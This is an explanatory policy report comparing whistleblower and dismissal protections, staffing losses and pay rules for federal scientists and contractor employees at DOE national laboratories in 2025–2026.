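A contractor employee who reports wrongdoing can seek protection under either a DOE regulation or a federal statute. The regulation is 10 CFR Part 708, which appears in eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*. It protects employees who tell DOE, Congress, their employer or certain other overseers about a substantial violation of law, a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, or fraud, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority. It also protects those who take part in congressional proceedings or who refuse work that would break a health or safety law or put people at risk of serious injury.

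Suppose the Argonne physicist tells a member of Congress that managers hid a radiation hazard, and the company then dismisses the physicist.

1. The physicist files a complaint with the DOE office that oversees the contract within 90 days, not counting up to 150 days spent on the company's own grievance procedure.
2. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates, normally within 60 days, and one of its administrative judges holds a hearing.
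3. The physicist must show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the physicist anyway.
4. The judge can order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. Either side can appeal to the head of the office and then to the Secretary, who should change the result only in extraordinary circumstances.

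Once the physicist has linked the dismissal to the disclosure, the company has to meet a higher standard of proof than a federal agency does in an ordinary misconduct appeal. But DOE runs the whole procedure, which is a serious weakness when DOE officials wanted the scientist dismissed, though it may not matter when the dispute is only between the scientist and the contractor.

DOE can also abolish Part 708 itself. In May 2026 it issued a rule, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), under which 21 parts of its regulations, including Part 708, would expire after a year unless DOE extended them. DOE called the change non-controversial. It withdrew the rule on July 9 after receiving adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal was still pending that month. There is little sign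 that DOE was singling out whistleblowers. The rule implemented an executive order on energy regulation, and when the Department of Energy (2026) rewrote its contracting rules that May, it kept the provisions that apply Part 708 to contractors.

The statute, Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, is more secure because only Congress can repeal it. It covers contractors' employees across most of the government and gives them three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the agency head then has 30 days to decide. If the agency head denies relief, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue the contractor in federal court and ask for a jury. Employers can't make staff sign these rights away. *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, by the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, notes that the burdens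 of proof are the same as for federal whistleblowers.

On this point the Argonne physicist is better off than a Schedule Policy/Career employee, who has to take a retaliation complaint to the agency that may have retaliated. But the statute does not cover disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities, so it excludes some people at laboratories that do intelligence work. Employees also generally have to choose between the statute and Part 708, though Part 708 becomes available again if the inspector general decides not to pursue the complaint.

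Both procedures protect people for reporting wrongdoing, but neither protects a scientific finding as such. If the physicist publishes a result that embarrasses the Secretary and the company then ends the physicist's employment, the publication may not count as a protected disclosure. If the physicist tells the inspector general that an official ordered the data changed, the law may protect that as a report of abuse of authority. Neither procedure covers a disclosure made only to a journalist.

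### When an official privately asks for a dismissal

Congress anticipated that an agency might ask a contractor to fire an employee. Under Section 4712, a reprisal is illegal "even if it is undertaken at the request of an executive branch official", unless the request is a "non-discretionary directive" within the official's authority. The separate statute for Defense Department and NASA contractors has the same rule, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General.

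A phone call from one of the Secretary's aides would not normally meet that exception, so the company could not defend itself by saying that DOE had asked. An order under the Brookhaven clause might, because the contractor would have to obey it. Together, the two provisions give officials a reason to put a demand for removal in writing and get the Secretary's approval, which makes the demand harder to deny later.

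The physicist may never find out about the call, since an at-will employer doesn't have to explain a dismissal. Filing a complaint could reveal it, because investigators under Part 708 can inspect records and take sworn statements, and both sides can ask the judge to order the release of documents. A physicist who learns of the call a year after the dismissal would probably be too late for Part 708, but could still go to the inspector general because the statute has a longer time limit.

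Even a successful complaint is only against the contractor. The head of the agency can consider disciplining the official who made the request, but doesn't have to. At DOE, that decision belongs to the Secretary, who may have been behind the request. The right to go to court is therefore especially valuable in a political case.

These protections apply only if the physicist reported wrongdoing. Someone whom an official dislikes for a campaign donation or an awkward paper has much weaker protection. Some states restrict political dismissals by private employers. A union agreement may also require a good reason for dismissal and let an outside arbitrator decide whether there was one. Under the Jefferson model, nothing in the personnel appendix can affect rights guaranteed by a union agreement, and the contractor can charge the cost of grievances and arbitration to DOE. President Trump's order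 against federal collective bargaining doesn't apply to private employers. But a union agreement protects only the staff it covers, who may not include the physicist.

### Political retaliation against the contractor

The contractor also has constitutional protection. In 1996 the Supreme Court decided two cases about small businesses that had lost work from local governments. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and criticized its commissioners at meetings and in local newspapers until they ended his contract. In the companion case, also on FindLaw, Northlake, Illinois, dropped O'Hare Truck Service from its list of towing companies after the owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported an opponent.

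In each case, the Court held by seven votes to two that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, much as it protects government employees. The majority reasoned that if the right depended on whether someone was an employee or a contractor, governments could avoid it by changing the label. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that contractors are usually corporations and that the contract they lose is rarely their whole business. His objection fits laboratory operators badly, because most of them are companies with a single contract.

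If DOE ended UChicago Argonne's contract because the university's president had criticized the White House, the company could rely on these decisions, but their protection would be limited. DOE would win if it could show that it would have ended the contract anyway, and a department can usually find some fault with a contractor's performance. Umbehr and O'Hare also sued under a statute that covers state and local officials, so a laboratory operator would need another legal basis for suing. The Court expressly left open whether bidders for new contracts have the same protection.

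The 1996 decisions protect the scientists even less, because the right belongs to the contractor and the First Amendment does not restrain a private company that dismisses its own employee. But the University of California and Iowa State University are public bodies, so their staff at the Berkeley and Ames laboratories can invoke the First Amendment against their employer. Scientists elsewhere might have a claim against officials who demanded their dismissal, but neither case involved a contractor's employee.

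Technical judgments made on the job may not count as protected speech. For fifteen years, a woman under contract to a county was mainly responsible for deciding whether firefighter applicants were medically fit. She sued, alleging retaliation over those decisions. A federal appeals court ruled against her because she had spoken as an employee, not as a private citizen, according to Justia's *King v. Board of County Commissioners* (2019). By the same reasoning, a laboratory scientist who writes a technical assessment as part of the job probably has no constitutional protection for its conclusions.

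### How political direction still reaches the laboratory

Officials who want to change what a laboratory does, or who works there, can usually do it by withdrawing a project's funding, without asking for anyone's dismissal. The contractor will then lay off the people working on the project. Lack of funds is a lawful reason for a layoff, so even a whistleblower would struggle to win a case if the company could show that it would have made the same cuts anyway. For now, a NIST physicist laid off for the same reason can at least appeal to the MSPB.

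DOE also influences contractors through the fees it pays them. Of the 16 contractor-run laboratories on its July 2026 list, 14 have contracts that provide wholly or partly for an award fee, which depends on how DOE rates the contractor's performance. The other two, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, have a different kind of incentive contract. Federal law requires contracting rules to link award fees to cost, schedule and performance, so an official who wanted to cut a fee to punish a laboratory for its scientists' opinions would have to present the cut as a judgment about performance.

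The government also directs contractors more openly, through conditions that apply to all federal contractors. Executive Order 14173 of January 2025 requires them to certify that they don't operate diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law. Until then, a standard clause in the Department of Energy's (DOE's) laboratory contracts had required a diversity plan. DOE has since issued a department-wide exception to that clause, according to OMB.report, and told contractors that it would no longer enforce it. In March 2026 DOE also published a notice about a petition from the America First Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, to rescind one of DOE's contract clauses. Successive administrations have used contract terms to steer the laboratories' personnel policies. These terms don't govern scientific conclusions, but people who work on the affected programs can lose their jobs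 because of them.

Rebidding threatens the operator more than the staff, who usually stay when the contract changes hands. It can still make managers cautious, because an operator that hopes for an extension has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with DOE. The operator also can't be sure that the 1996 decisions would help if it lost a new competition. In DOE's July list, half of the 16 contracts were due to end before 2028, although DOE has since extended Argonne's. The risk varies a good deal among laboratories. Stanford has run SLAC since 1962, and the list records no competition for that contract. Fermilab's contract could run until 2044 if DOE grants every possible extension.

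Security clearances affect both civil service and contractor scientists. DOE can suspend a laboratory employee's clearance (officially an "access authorization"), which requires the employee to stop classified work. Under the Jefferson model, if the director can't find the employee a suitable job that doesn't require a clearance, and the contracting officer agrees that none exists, the director may grant leave at full base pay until DOE decides the case. If DOE revokes the clearance, a scientist who does only classified work may lose their job, even if nobody has complained about the work.

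A tenured civil servant is not much better protected against losing a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board can review whether an agency followed the required procedure in denying a clearance, but not whether the security concern was justified. An official who controls clearances may therefore be able to get around the other protections for scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and for federal staff in classified programs. The two physicists who study superconductors face much less risk if their work doesn't require a clearance.

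The table compares a tenured civil servant outside Schedule Policy/Career with a contractor employee who works at will.

| Form of pressure | Civil servant | Contractor employee |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal without a stated reason | Unlawful; the agency must prove its case if the employee appeals to the MSPB | Usually lawful, unless a union agreement or company policy says otherwise |
| Loss of tenure through reclassification | Possible if the President declares that the post influences policy | Not applicable, and the employee has no such tenure to lose |
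| Dismissal for party loyalty | Title 5 forbids it, and so does the First Amendment for most posts | First Amendment claim if the employer is a public university; otherwise mainly state law or a union agreement |
| Retaliation for reporting wrongdoing | Complaint to the OSC, then the MSPB | Part 708, or the inspector general and then a jury trial |
| Punishment for an unwelcome finding | No right to the finding itself, but the agency needs cause to dismiss | Little protection unless the employee also reported wrongdoing |
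| Private request from an official for a dismissal | The agency must still follow the removal procedure | No excuse for retaliating against a whistleblower; otherwise the company can refuse or comply |
| Formal order to remove someone | The agency must still prove cause | DOE can order removal from the contract with the Secretary's approval, where the contract has a clause like Brookhaven's |
| Hiring freeze | Applies to the agency | Does not apply to the contractor |
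| Layoff | Federal ranking rules, usually 60 days' notice and a limited appeal | Company policy, with DOE approval for layoffs of 100 people or more |
| Withdrawal of a program's funding | Little protection | Little protection |
| Pressure through fees, contract conditions or rebidding | Not applicable, because officials already direct the agency | No right for the employee; the contractor may have a First Amendment claim |
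| Loss of a security clearance | The MSPB can review the procedure but not the merits | No MSPB review; paid leave may be available while DOE decides |

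## Staff losses in 2025 and 2026 at federal agencies and contractor-run laboratories

Federal science agencies lost a much larger share of their staff in 2025 than contractor-run laboratories did, even though a tenured civil servant is harder to dismiss than a contractor employee. Few of the civil servants who left went through the removal procedures in Title 5. The administration made most of its cuts by paying people to resign and by not replacing those who left. It also fired recent hires, who had little protection against dismissal.

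### Four ways to shrink the federal workforce

President Trump froze federal hiring on January 20, 2025, with exemptions for work such as immigration enforcement and national security. The freeze had become indefinite by June 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). A freeze shrinks the workforce through ordinary turnover rather than dismissals. In the year after the freeze began, 5,038 people left DOE's federal workforce and the department hired 512.

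On January 28, OPM emailed federal workers an offer titled "A Fork in the Road". People who agreed to resign by September 30 could stop working and keep their pay and benefits until then, and some of those close to retirement could stay on the payroll until December. About 154,000 people, or 7% of the federal workforce, left under this "deferred resignation" program, according to Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026). Some agencies repeated the offer in the spring. At DOE, most of the people who accepted did so in this second round. Northey and Marshall (2025) reported in *Thousands of workers leaving DOE ahead of deeper cuts* that more than 3,000 people had responded to the second offer by mid-April.

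These resignations were only partly voluntary. Many DOE employees accepted the offer because they expected layoffs and did not want to lose their jobs without the program's benefits, according to Wu and Smith (2026), in *One Year into the Trump Administration*. DOE paid participants at least $235 million while they were on leave, according to GAO's *DOE Workforce*. That is roughly $78,000 for each of about 3,000 people.

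In February, agencies began firing probationary employees. The Forest Service told its probationary employees, including some who had already offered to resign, that it was terminating them "for performance", according to Scientific American. DOE's firings began on February 13. A union president said the department had fired 2,000 people, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *Change Is Coming*. That figure is probably too high, or includes people who soon returned, because GAO counted only about 6,700 probationary terminations at 22 large agencies all year. DOE also fired 300 to 400 people at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its nuclear weapons agency, and within days tried to recall some of them because they dealt with national security secrets.

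NIST fired 73 probationary employees in March. It had hired 42 of them under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that supports the American semiconductor industry. A federal judge in California had already found that OPM lacked the authority to order such firings, according to Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff*.

Later that month a Maryland court also ordered reinstatements. The Maryland and California orders together covered about 20 agencies until higher courts suspended them. In the meantime, some people were fired and reinstated several times. Agencies put others on leave and kept them from returning to work for months, in some cases until December, according to Zhang's *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026).

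Formal layoffs, known as reductions in force, removed few scientists. The 22 agencies completed about 6,300 layoffs in 2025, nearly all at the departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services. Zhang found 807 layoffs at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but none at DOE, NIST, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), or the U.S. Geological Survey.

The administration tried to cut more staff during the government shutdown in October 2025, when the departments of Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services issued around 1,300 layoff notices. A court paused the layoffs, and in November Congress canceled them and barred new ones until January 30, 2026, in the law that ended the shutdown.

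### How much the science agencies shrank

GAO compared each agency's workforce in December 2024 with its workforce in January 2026.

| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 1,719 | 1,161 | -32.5% |
| Department of Energy (federal staff only) | 17,607 | 12,431 | -29.4% |
| NASA | 17,999 | 14,267 | -20.7% |
| Health and Human Services, including NIH | 93,035 | 74,795 | -19.6% |
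| Commerce, including NIST and NOAA | 48,804 | 41,606 | -14.7% |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | -11.3% |

The number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% in a single year, according to Zhang, compared with 8% from 1998 to 2024. Zhang counts more than 15,000 departures from science agencies in 2025, about 5,000 of them by deferred resignation. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports the Partnership for Public Service's estimate of nearly 118,000 lost between September 2024 and February 2026, but the Partnership must be using a much broader definition of a science agency.

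Estimates of DOE's staff losses range from about 16% to 29.4%. OPM's records show a net loss of 2,831 people between January 20, 2025 and the end of January 2026, according to E&E News' *Trump admin details enviro agency exodus*. That is about 16% of GAO's starting figure of 17,607. GAO's own rate of 29.4% may be too high, because it took the starting figure from OPM's database and the final figure from DOE, and the two may not count the same people. DOE's own counts fell 22%, from 15,966 in March 2025 to 12,431 in January 2026, but they leave out the first two months. In November 2026 GAO put the decline during 2025 at about 25%, which is probably the best single estimate.

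Much of the disagreement comes from deferred resignations. OPM recorded 1,790 of them at DOE, while the department's own data show more than 3,000. DOE has also made its losses look smaller by leaving out people who accepted deferred resignation. E&E News' *DOE clarifies position on staffing departures* reports that after Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House hearing that fewer than 1,000 people had left, the department explained that his figure excluded this group because they were technically still employees.

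NIST lost more than 700 people and shrank by 17%, according to Zhang. Only about 80 of them took deferred resignation, and NIST fired 73 probationary employees in March. Together, these two groups make up less than a quarter of the departures.

NIST's computing and cybersecurity laboratory lost a larger share of its staff than the agency as a whole. It lost about 89 people and had 289 left in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If it hired nobody in the meantime, it lost 89 of 378 people, or 24%.

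### Layoffs and buyouts at the laboratories

The contractor-run laboratories also cut jobs. The table shows each reduction as a share of the laboratory's headcount where a headcount is available. The Fermilab and Argonne figures are the maximum number of people who could accept a buyout.

| Laboratory | Reduction | Share of staff | Cause the laboratory gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | 114 laid off, May 2025 | 114 ÷ 3,700 = 3.1% | Stop-work orders, new federal directives and budget shifts |
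| National Laboratory of the Rockies | 134 laid off, February 2026 | 134 ÷ 3,586 = 3.7% | Current and projected funding, and DOE priorities |
| Pacific Northwest | 90 filled and 40 vacant posts to go, August 2025 | Not calculated | Uncertainty about the 2026 budget |
| Thomas Jefferson | 19 resignations, and at least 46 layoffs planned for January 2026 | 65 ÷ about 930 = 7% | Restructuring for new research |
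| Lawrence Berkeley | Unspecified cuts planned by October 2025 | Unknown share of about 3,800 | The 2026 budget |
| Fermilab | Buyout, September 2025, reportedly for up to 200 people | 200 ÷ 2,000 = at most 10% | Matching staff to DOE and national priorities |
| Argonne | Buyout for up to 60 people, August 2025 | 60 ÷ 3,836 = at most 1.6% | Changing research priorities |
| Brookhaven | About 20 laid off, July 2026 | 20 ÷ 2,970 = 0.7% | Partly the closing of its particle collider |

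The National Laboratory of the Rockies, in Colorado, had the largest confirmed layoffs. Until December 2025 it was the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, with nearly 3,700 employees, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration budget shifts lead to layoffs at key federal renewable energy*. It cut 114 jobs in the first round and 134 in the second, a total of 248, or 6.7% of the original staff. The laboratory's explanations are in Marshall (2025), *National Renewable Energy Laboratory slashes 114 jobs*, and Marshall (2026), *DOE renewable lab slashes 134 jobs*. The percentage may be slightly lower, because The Colorado Sun describes the first 114 as "staff and contracting positions".

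Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, cut jobs because of a budget that Congress had not yet passed. The White House had proposed cutting the laboratory's funding by more than 30%, and the laboratory's director, Steven Ashby, told staff that managers were preparing for cuts in some programs (Marshall, 2025, *DOE lab to slash 130 jobs as Trump budget cuts loom*). The director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gave a similar reason in a video to staff, calling reductions "unavoidable" (Marshall, 2025, *'Unavoidable' layoffs coming to DOE lab*). A president's budget proposal can lead to layoffs at laboratories even if Congress later rejects it.

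Two laboratories denied that federal cuts caused their staff losses. Jens Dilling, the director of the Thomas Jefferson laboratory, asked for 65 resignations to reduce the workforce by 7%. He approved only 19 and planned layoffs to make up the difference. Dilling said the decision was independent of federal budget and staff cuts, according to WHRO's *Jefferson Lab to lay off at least 46 employees in early 2026*.

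Fermilab also denied that its buyout was connected to the proposed budget, which would have cut its funding by more than 9%, according to WTTW News' *Staff Shakeup at Fermilab and Argonne as Buyouts Follow Budgeted Funding Drop*. These denials are hard to check, since a laboratory that depends on DOE has a reason not to blame it. But laboratories also lay people off for ordinary reasons. Fermilab had dismissed about 2.5% of its workforce in November 2024, before Trump took office, to close a budget shortfall. The Brookhaven layoffs followed the end of the laboratory's main experiment (MacGowan, 2026, *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers*).

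These rates are not directly comparable with those for federal agencies, because the agency figures are net changes that include every retirement, resignation and new hire, whereas the laboratory figures cover only layoffs and buyouts. Comparing exit programs with each other is fairer, and the federal losses are still larger. About 19% of DOE's federal staff took deferred resignation. The largest buyout in the table could have removed at most 10% of Fermilab's staff, and both rounds of layoffs at the National Laboratory of the Rockies came to less than 7%.

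DOE completed no formal layoffs among its own employees in 2025, while the National Laboratory of the Rockies alone laid off 114 people that May. Ranking rules, notice periods, lawsuits and eventually Congress hindered federal layoffs, but laboratory contractors faced far fewer obstacles.

### Speed, selection and cause

OPM sent out its resignation offer eight days after the inauguration, and DOE began firing probationary employees after 24 days. The first big layoff at a laboratory came after 105 days, in Colorado. Other laboratories moved more slowly. According to *PNNL layoffs prompt criticism, concern amid budget cuts* (Beaver, 2025), Ashby warned staff at Pacific Northwest in early June that he was reviewing possible reductions. The laboratory asked for volunteers in mid-August, and involuntary departures were still to come in September. The Jefferson laboratory announced its layoff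 target in the summer and scheduled the layoffs for late January.

These months gave staff time to look for other work and politicians time to object. The dismissals themselves could still be abrupt. Employees at the Jefferson laboratory were to learn of their dismissal and leave on the same day, with two weeks' pay and severance of up to $50,000. Dan Howe, a biofuels researcher at Pacific Northwest, told Beaver that the laboratory had boxed up his office and shipped his things to him.

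The two groups also differed in who decided which people would go. Under deferred resignation, federal employees chose whether to leave. DOE had little control over which skills it lost, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities*. The probationary firings were based mainly on how recently someone had started a job, which does not measure how well they did it.

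At the laboratories, managers chose whom to lay off. The Jefferson laboratory planned to rate nearly all its employees on length of service and performance, with more weight on unusual skills and on how much the laboratory needed their jobs. Managers would review the decisions and share them with DOE. Pacific Northwest first asked for volunteers in 53 units and then turned to involuntary layoffs. These procedures allowed managers to keep the people they most needed. They would also have allowed a manager to quietly add someone DOE disliked to the layoffs, although these accounts give no evidence that anyone did.

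Asked about expected layoffs at the laboratories, a DOE spokesperson said that the contractors had discretion over personnel and that the department could not confirm their estimates, according to Utility Dive. The contracts do give contractors that discretion, but the department had itself proposed cutting the Colorado laboratory's budget from $686 million to $299 million, and the contractor could not have offset a cut of that size by choosing whom to lay off.

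The causes also differed. At the federal agencies, the staff cuts came from presidential orders and exceeded what any budget had called for. In March 2025 Congress passed a funding law that paid for the existing federal workforce, but the administration reduced it anyway, according to *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research institute in Washington. Trump's budget for 2026 proposed shrinking the workforce by about 6%, but the administration had already cut it by nearly 10% by November 2025.

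NIST also lost staff out of proportion to its proposed budget cuts. It had already lost about a sixth of its staff when Congress took up a spending package for 2026 that would cut only $13 million from its laboratory programs. The head of its computing laboratory described the proposed funding as "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen.

The contractor-run laboratories mostly attributed their staff losses to money or research priorities. The exception was the first round of job cuts in Colorado, for which the laboratory also cited stop-work orders and new federal directives. Federal officials could not email a resignation offer to every employee of a contractor such as UChicago Argonne, but they could order a laboratory to stop a project, which left it with staff it could no longer pay.

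Contractor employees risked a loss of pay during government shutdowns that federal staff mostly escaped. During the October 2025 shutdown, Dilling said that the Jefferson laboratory would furlough 900 people if it ran out of reserve funds, and that they would get no back pay because the laboratory had no contract under which to charge for their time. The law that ended the shutdown guaranteed back pay to affected federal employees.

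### The National Energy Technology Laboratory

Most of DOE's federal employees manage programs, grants and contracts, so they are a poor match for laboratory scientists. The closest comparison is the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), the only DOE laboratory that the government runs itself. Its scientists are civil servants who work alongside some contractor staff. NETL has sites in Pittsburgh; Morgantown, West Virginia; and Albany, Oregon.

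Just after midnight on February 14, 2025, NETL's probationary employees received an email firing them. Their union estimated that 56 people lost their jobs, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2025). The laboratory had about 1,400 people, including a few hundred contractors, so the firings removed about 4% of the total, or about 5% of the federal staff if 300 were contractors. A few dozen more had accepted the first resignation offer. The firings removed a larger share of staff than the Colorado laboratory's first round of cuts did nearly three months later.

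When the California court ordered their reinstatement in mid-March, several of those fired told the newspaper that they did not know if they would return, because they expected more layoffs.

Two of the people NETL fired had recently moved between contractor and federal employment. One, a materials researcher, had worked at NETL for several years as a contractor employee. In 2024 he became a federal employee to lead a team bringing his manufacturing process to market. The move put him on probation, and the government fired him. He would probably have kept his job in February if he had stayed with the contractor, since the order covered only federal staff.

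The other was Alexander Dudchenko, who had left Stanford's SLAC laboratory to work at NETL on extracting rare earth minerals from water. Trump had just named critical minerals in declaring an energy emergency. After NETL fired him, Dudchenko returned to SLAC. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show how changing employers could matter more than the value of someone's research.

The losses at NETL seem to have continued, though the evidence is indirect. According to GAO, DOE recorded 83 departures of federal employees in West Virginia between late June 2025 and early January 2026. Most DOE employees in the state probably work at NETL's Morgantown site, which had about 500 employees in December 2025, according to NETL (2025). If all 83 worked there, the site lost about 14% of its staff (83 of 583) in half a year. The rate for federal employees could be higher, because the 500 may include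 contractor staff, or lower, because some of the 83 may have worked elsewhere in the state.

NETL's mission complicates the comparison. Its research aims to make coal more competitive and to improve oil and gas production, both of which the administration favors. NETL also receives money from DOE's fossil energy account, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025). The Colorado laboratory depends mainly on the department's renewable energy and efficiency office, and the White House wanted to cut that office's support for the laboratory from $589 million to $268 million. Based on mission alone, NETL should have done much better than the Colorado laboratory.

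This difference in research subject makes the comparison more convincing for the firings of February 2025. Working on a favored subject did not protect NETL's new employees, which suggests that they lost their jobs because of their federal status. Wu and Smith found that DOE's fossil energy office also lost nearly a third of its staff in the first half of 2025. The comparison is less useful for the later layoffs in Colorado, because a federally run renewable energy laboratory would have faced the same budget cuts and might have lost as many people or more.

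NETL is also unusual in having one part that does research and another that oversees federal spending on outside projects. It had added up to 150 people to administer the Biden-era clean energy laws. Many of them were probably still on probation in February 2025, so some of the firings reflect a burst of hiring that a purely scientific laboratory would not have had.

### Motive, expertise and cuts that Congress refused

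Headcounts can't show why officials wanted fewer scientists. Deferred resignation was open to nearly every federal employee, so it did not single out people for their politics. But the losses were greatest in offices that the Biden administration had created or enlarged. DOE's infrastructure offices lost 55% of their staff by June 2025, and the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations lost 84%. Wu and Smith offer a less political explanation for part of this. These offices had hired many people from the private sector, often for remote work, which the Trump administration ended.

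The October 2025 layoff notices are better evidence of a political motive. According to Wu and Smith, DOE's leaders told staff in four offices that they might be fired, transferred or reassigned because they had worked on Biden-era programs. Civil servants are supposed to carry out the programs of whichever administration is in office, so punishing them for doing so would clearly be politicization. The department could, however, have described the notices as part of closing programs it no longer wanted.

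It is even harder to tell a change of policy from a punishment at the contractor-run laboratories. Secretary Wright told a Senate committee that he wanted to "get the political science, not the real science, out of labs". The remark suggests that he regarded some of the laboratories' research as political, but it doesn't show that he wanted any particular person to leave.

Total headcounts are also a poor measure of the skills lost. In DOE's office for cleaning up nuclear sites, 14 nuclear engineers left in fiscal year 2025 and 19 remained, a loss of about 42%, according to GAO. The office also lost 55 general physical scientists and kept 117, a loss of 32%. Both rates are well above the department's average. At NIST, the manager of the program that checks commercial encryption products for government use said his team had shortened its backlog "in spite of" the departures. A recent sample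 of 30 products had taken an average of 348 days each.

Some of the staff DOE lost oversaw its contractors. About half of the department's field lawyers who handle contracts and oversee the laboratories are gone, according to Wu and Smith. The NNSA's federal workforce fell by 236 people, or 11.9%, while overseeing about 70,000 contractor employees, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*. In the short term, these losses are more likely to delay funding for laboratory scientists than to give them greater freedom from political control.

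DOE hired 193 people between January and May 2026, more than in the last eleven months of 2025, but more people still left than joined, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These figures exclude the NNSA. More than a third of the people the department hired after February 2025 were political staff, while nearly 90% of those who left were career employees, so the new hires do not fully replace the lost expertise.

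Records of completed layoffs also leave out the cuts that Congress prevented. In July 2025 there were reports that the Colorado and Pacific Northwest laboratories might each lose around 1,000 people, and laboratory officials said that more than 3,000 jobs could go nationally. Actual layoffs were much smaller. By late August, Ashby expected to get through the budget uncertainty with "far fewer lost jobs than originally feared". Congress later gave DOE's non-defense programs $15.0 billion for 2026, down from $17.0 billion the year before, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief*. That cut of about 12% was far smaller than the White House had wanted for the two laboratories.

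The laboratories' losses were therefore relatively low partly because Congress did not approve the original proposals, and another Congress might have. The administration's 2027 request for the same non-defense programs is $12.5 billion and includes a 52% cut at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, according to PV Tech's *US DOE proposes 52% cut to National Laboratory of the Rockies funding*.

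## Pay rules and actual pay under each arrangement

Federal law limits most civil servants' salaries to $197,200 in 2026. Contractor-run laboratories can pay more, but DOE approves their salary budgets, and in 2010 it ordered a two-year freeze on most of their employees' pay. Pay matters to politicization because a scientist with a better offer elsewhere has less reason to fear dismissal, and because officials who control raises and bonuses can use them to reward compliance.

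### How a federal agency sets pay

On the General Schedule, a scientist's salary depends on the job's grade, the step within that grade and the location. Locality pay adds 33.94% to base pay around Washington, D.C. The total can't exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political officials.

In OPM's 2026 pay table for the Seattle area, the top grade (GS-15) starts at $166,283, but this cap holds steps 7 to 10 at $197,200. Without it, step 10 would pay about $216,000.

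NIST sorts nearly all its jobs into four career paths, one of them for scientists and engineers, and divides each path into five pay bands. The bands are wider than General Schedule grades, so managers have more room to match an outside offer without promoting anyone. However, the Washington pay chart in NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) stops at $197,200, the same maximum as the General Schedule.

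Salaries in recent job notices for NIST's AI evaluation center go up to the cap. In December 2025, NIST (2025) advertised for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco at $120,579 to $195,200, the top figure being that year's cap. A job testing the most advanced AI models, which closed to applications on February 23, 2026, offered $121,785 to $197,200, according to FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. NIST used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the competitive process, for another research post at the center because it had a "severe shortage of candidates".

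Agencies can pay more by using special rates, which are higher pay scales for hard-to-fill jobs, although these rates can't exceed level IV either. They can also pay recruitment, relocation and retention incentives. A recruitment incentive is usually up to 25% of basic pay for each year the employee promises to stay, and the agency can pay it at the start, in installments or at the end. But most employees can't receive more than $253,100 in total in 2026, and the agency has to defer anything above that to a later year.

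### Critical pay

The main way around the salary cap is "critical position pay", which Congress created in 1990 for jobs that need an extremely high level of expertise and are critical to an important mission. OPM must approve each use, and the law allows no more than 800 such positions across the government at one time.

Agencies have barely used critical position pay authority. In 2025 they had permission to use it for 65 positions but paid only 25 people under it, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). Under the old rules, an agency needed the President's written approval to pay more than level I of the Executive Schedule. The Federal Register (2026) reports that no agency had requested that approval since OPM wrote those rules in 2008.

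OPM relaxed the rules for critical position pay in August 2026. Agencies can now request salaries up to level I ($253,100) without showing "exceptional circumstances", and OPM's director can approve higher ones. In *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, Kupor (2026) encouraged agencies to use the authority fully and named "advanced research leaders" among the suitable candidates. Agencies must still explain why their other pay tools would not work and why the candidate is exceptionally well qualified.

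The largest expansion of critical pay so far is for a different group, people working on investment programs related to national security. In May 2026 President Trump approved critical pay of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 of them. These positions count toward the 800-position limit, so they could take up half of it.

Critical pay is also easier to take away than an ordinary salary. Chapter 75 normally lets a tenured employee appeal a pay cut to the MSPB. Under the August rule, an employee can't appeal the loss of critical pay if the agency said in advance that the rate was temporary and subject to annual review. A scientist who earns $253,100 in a job that would otherwise pay $197,200 could therefore lose $55,900 a year, or 22%, without a hearing. The rule leaves other legal remedies in place, such as a whistleblower's complaint to the OSC.

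### How a laboratory contractor sets pay

Contractor-run laboratories base their pay on market rates instead of a government pay scale. The Department of Energy's model personnel appendix for the Thomas Jefferson laboratory sets out the procedure.

1. The laboratory compares its salaries with survey data on similar jobs elsewhere.
2. At least 60 days before the new salary year, it sends DOE a Compensation Increase Plan, which states the raises it wants to give as a percentage of its payroll.
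3. DOE's contracting officer approves the plan.
4. The laboratory's managers divide the money among the staff.

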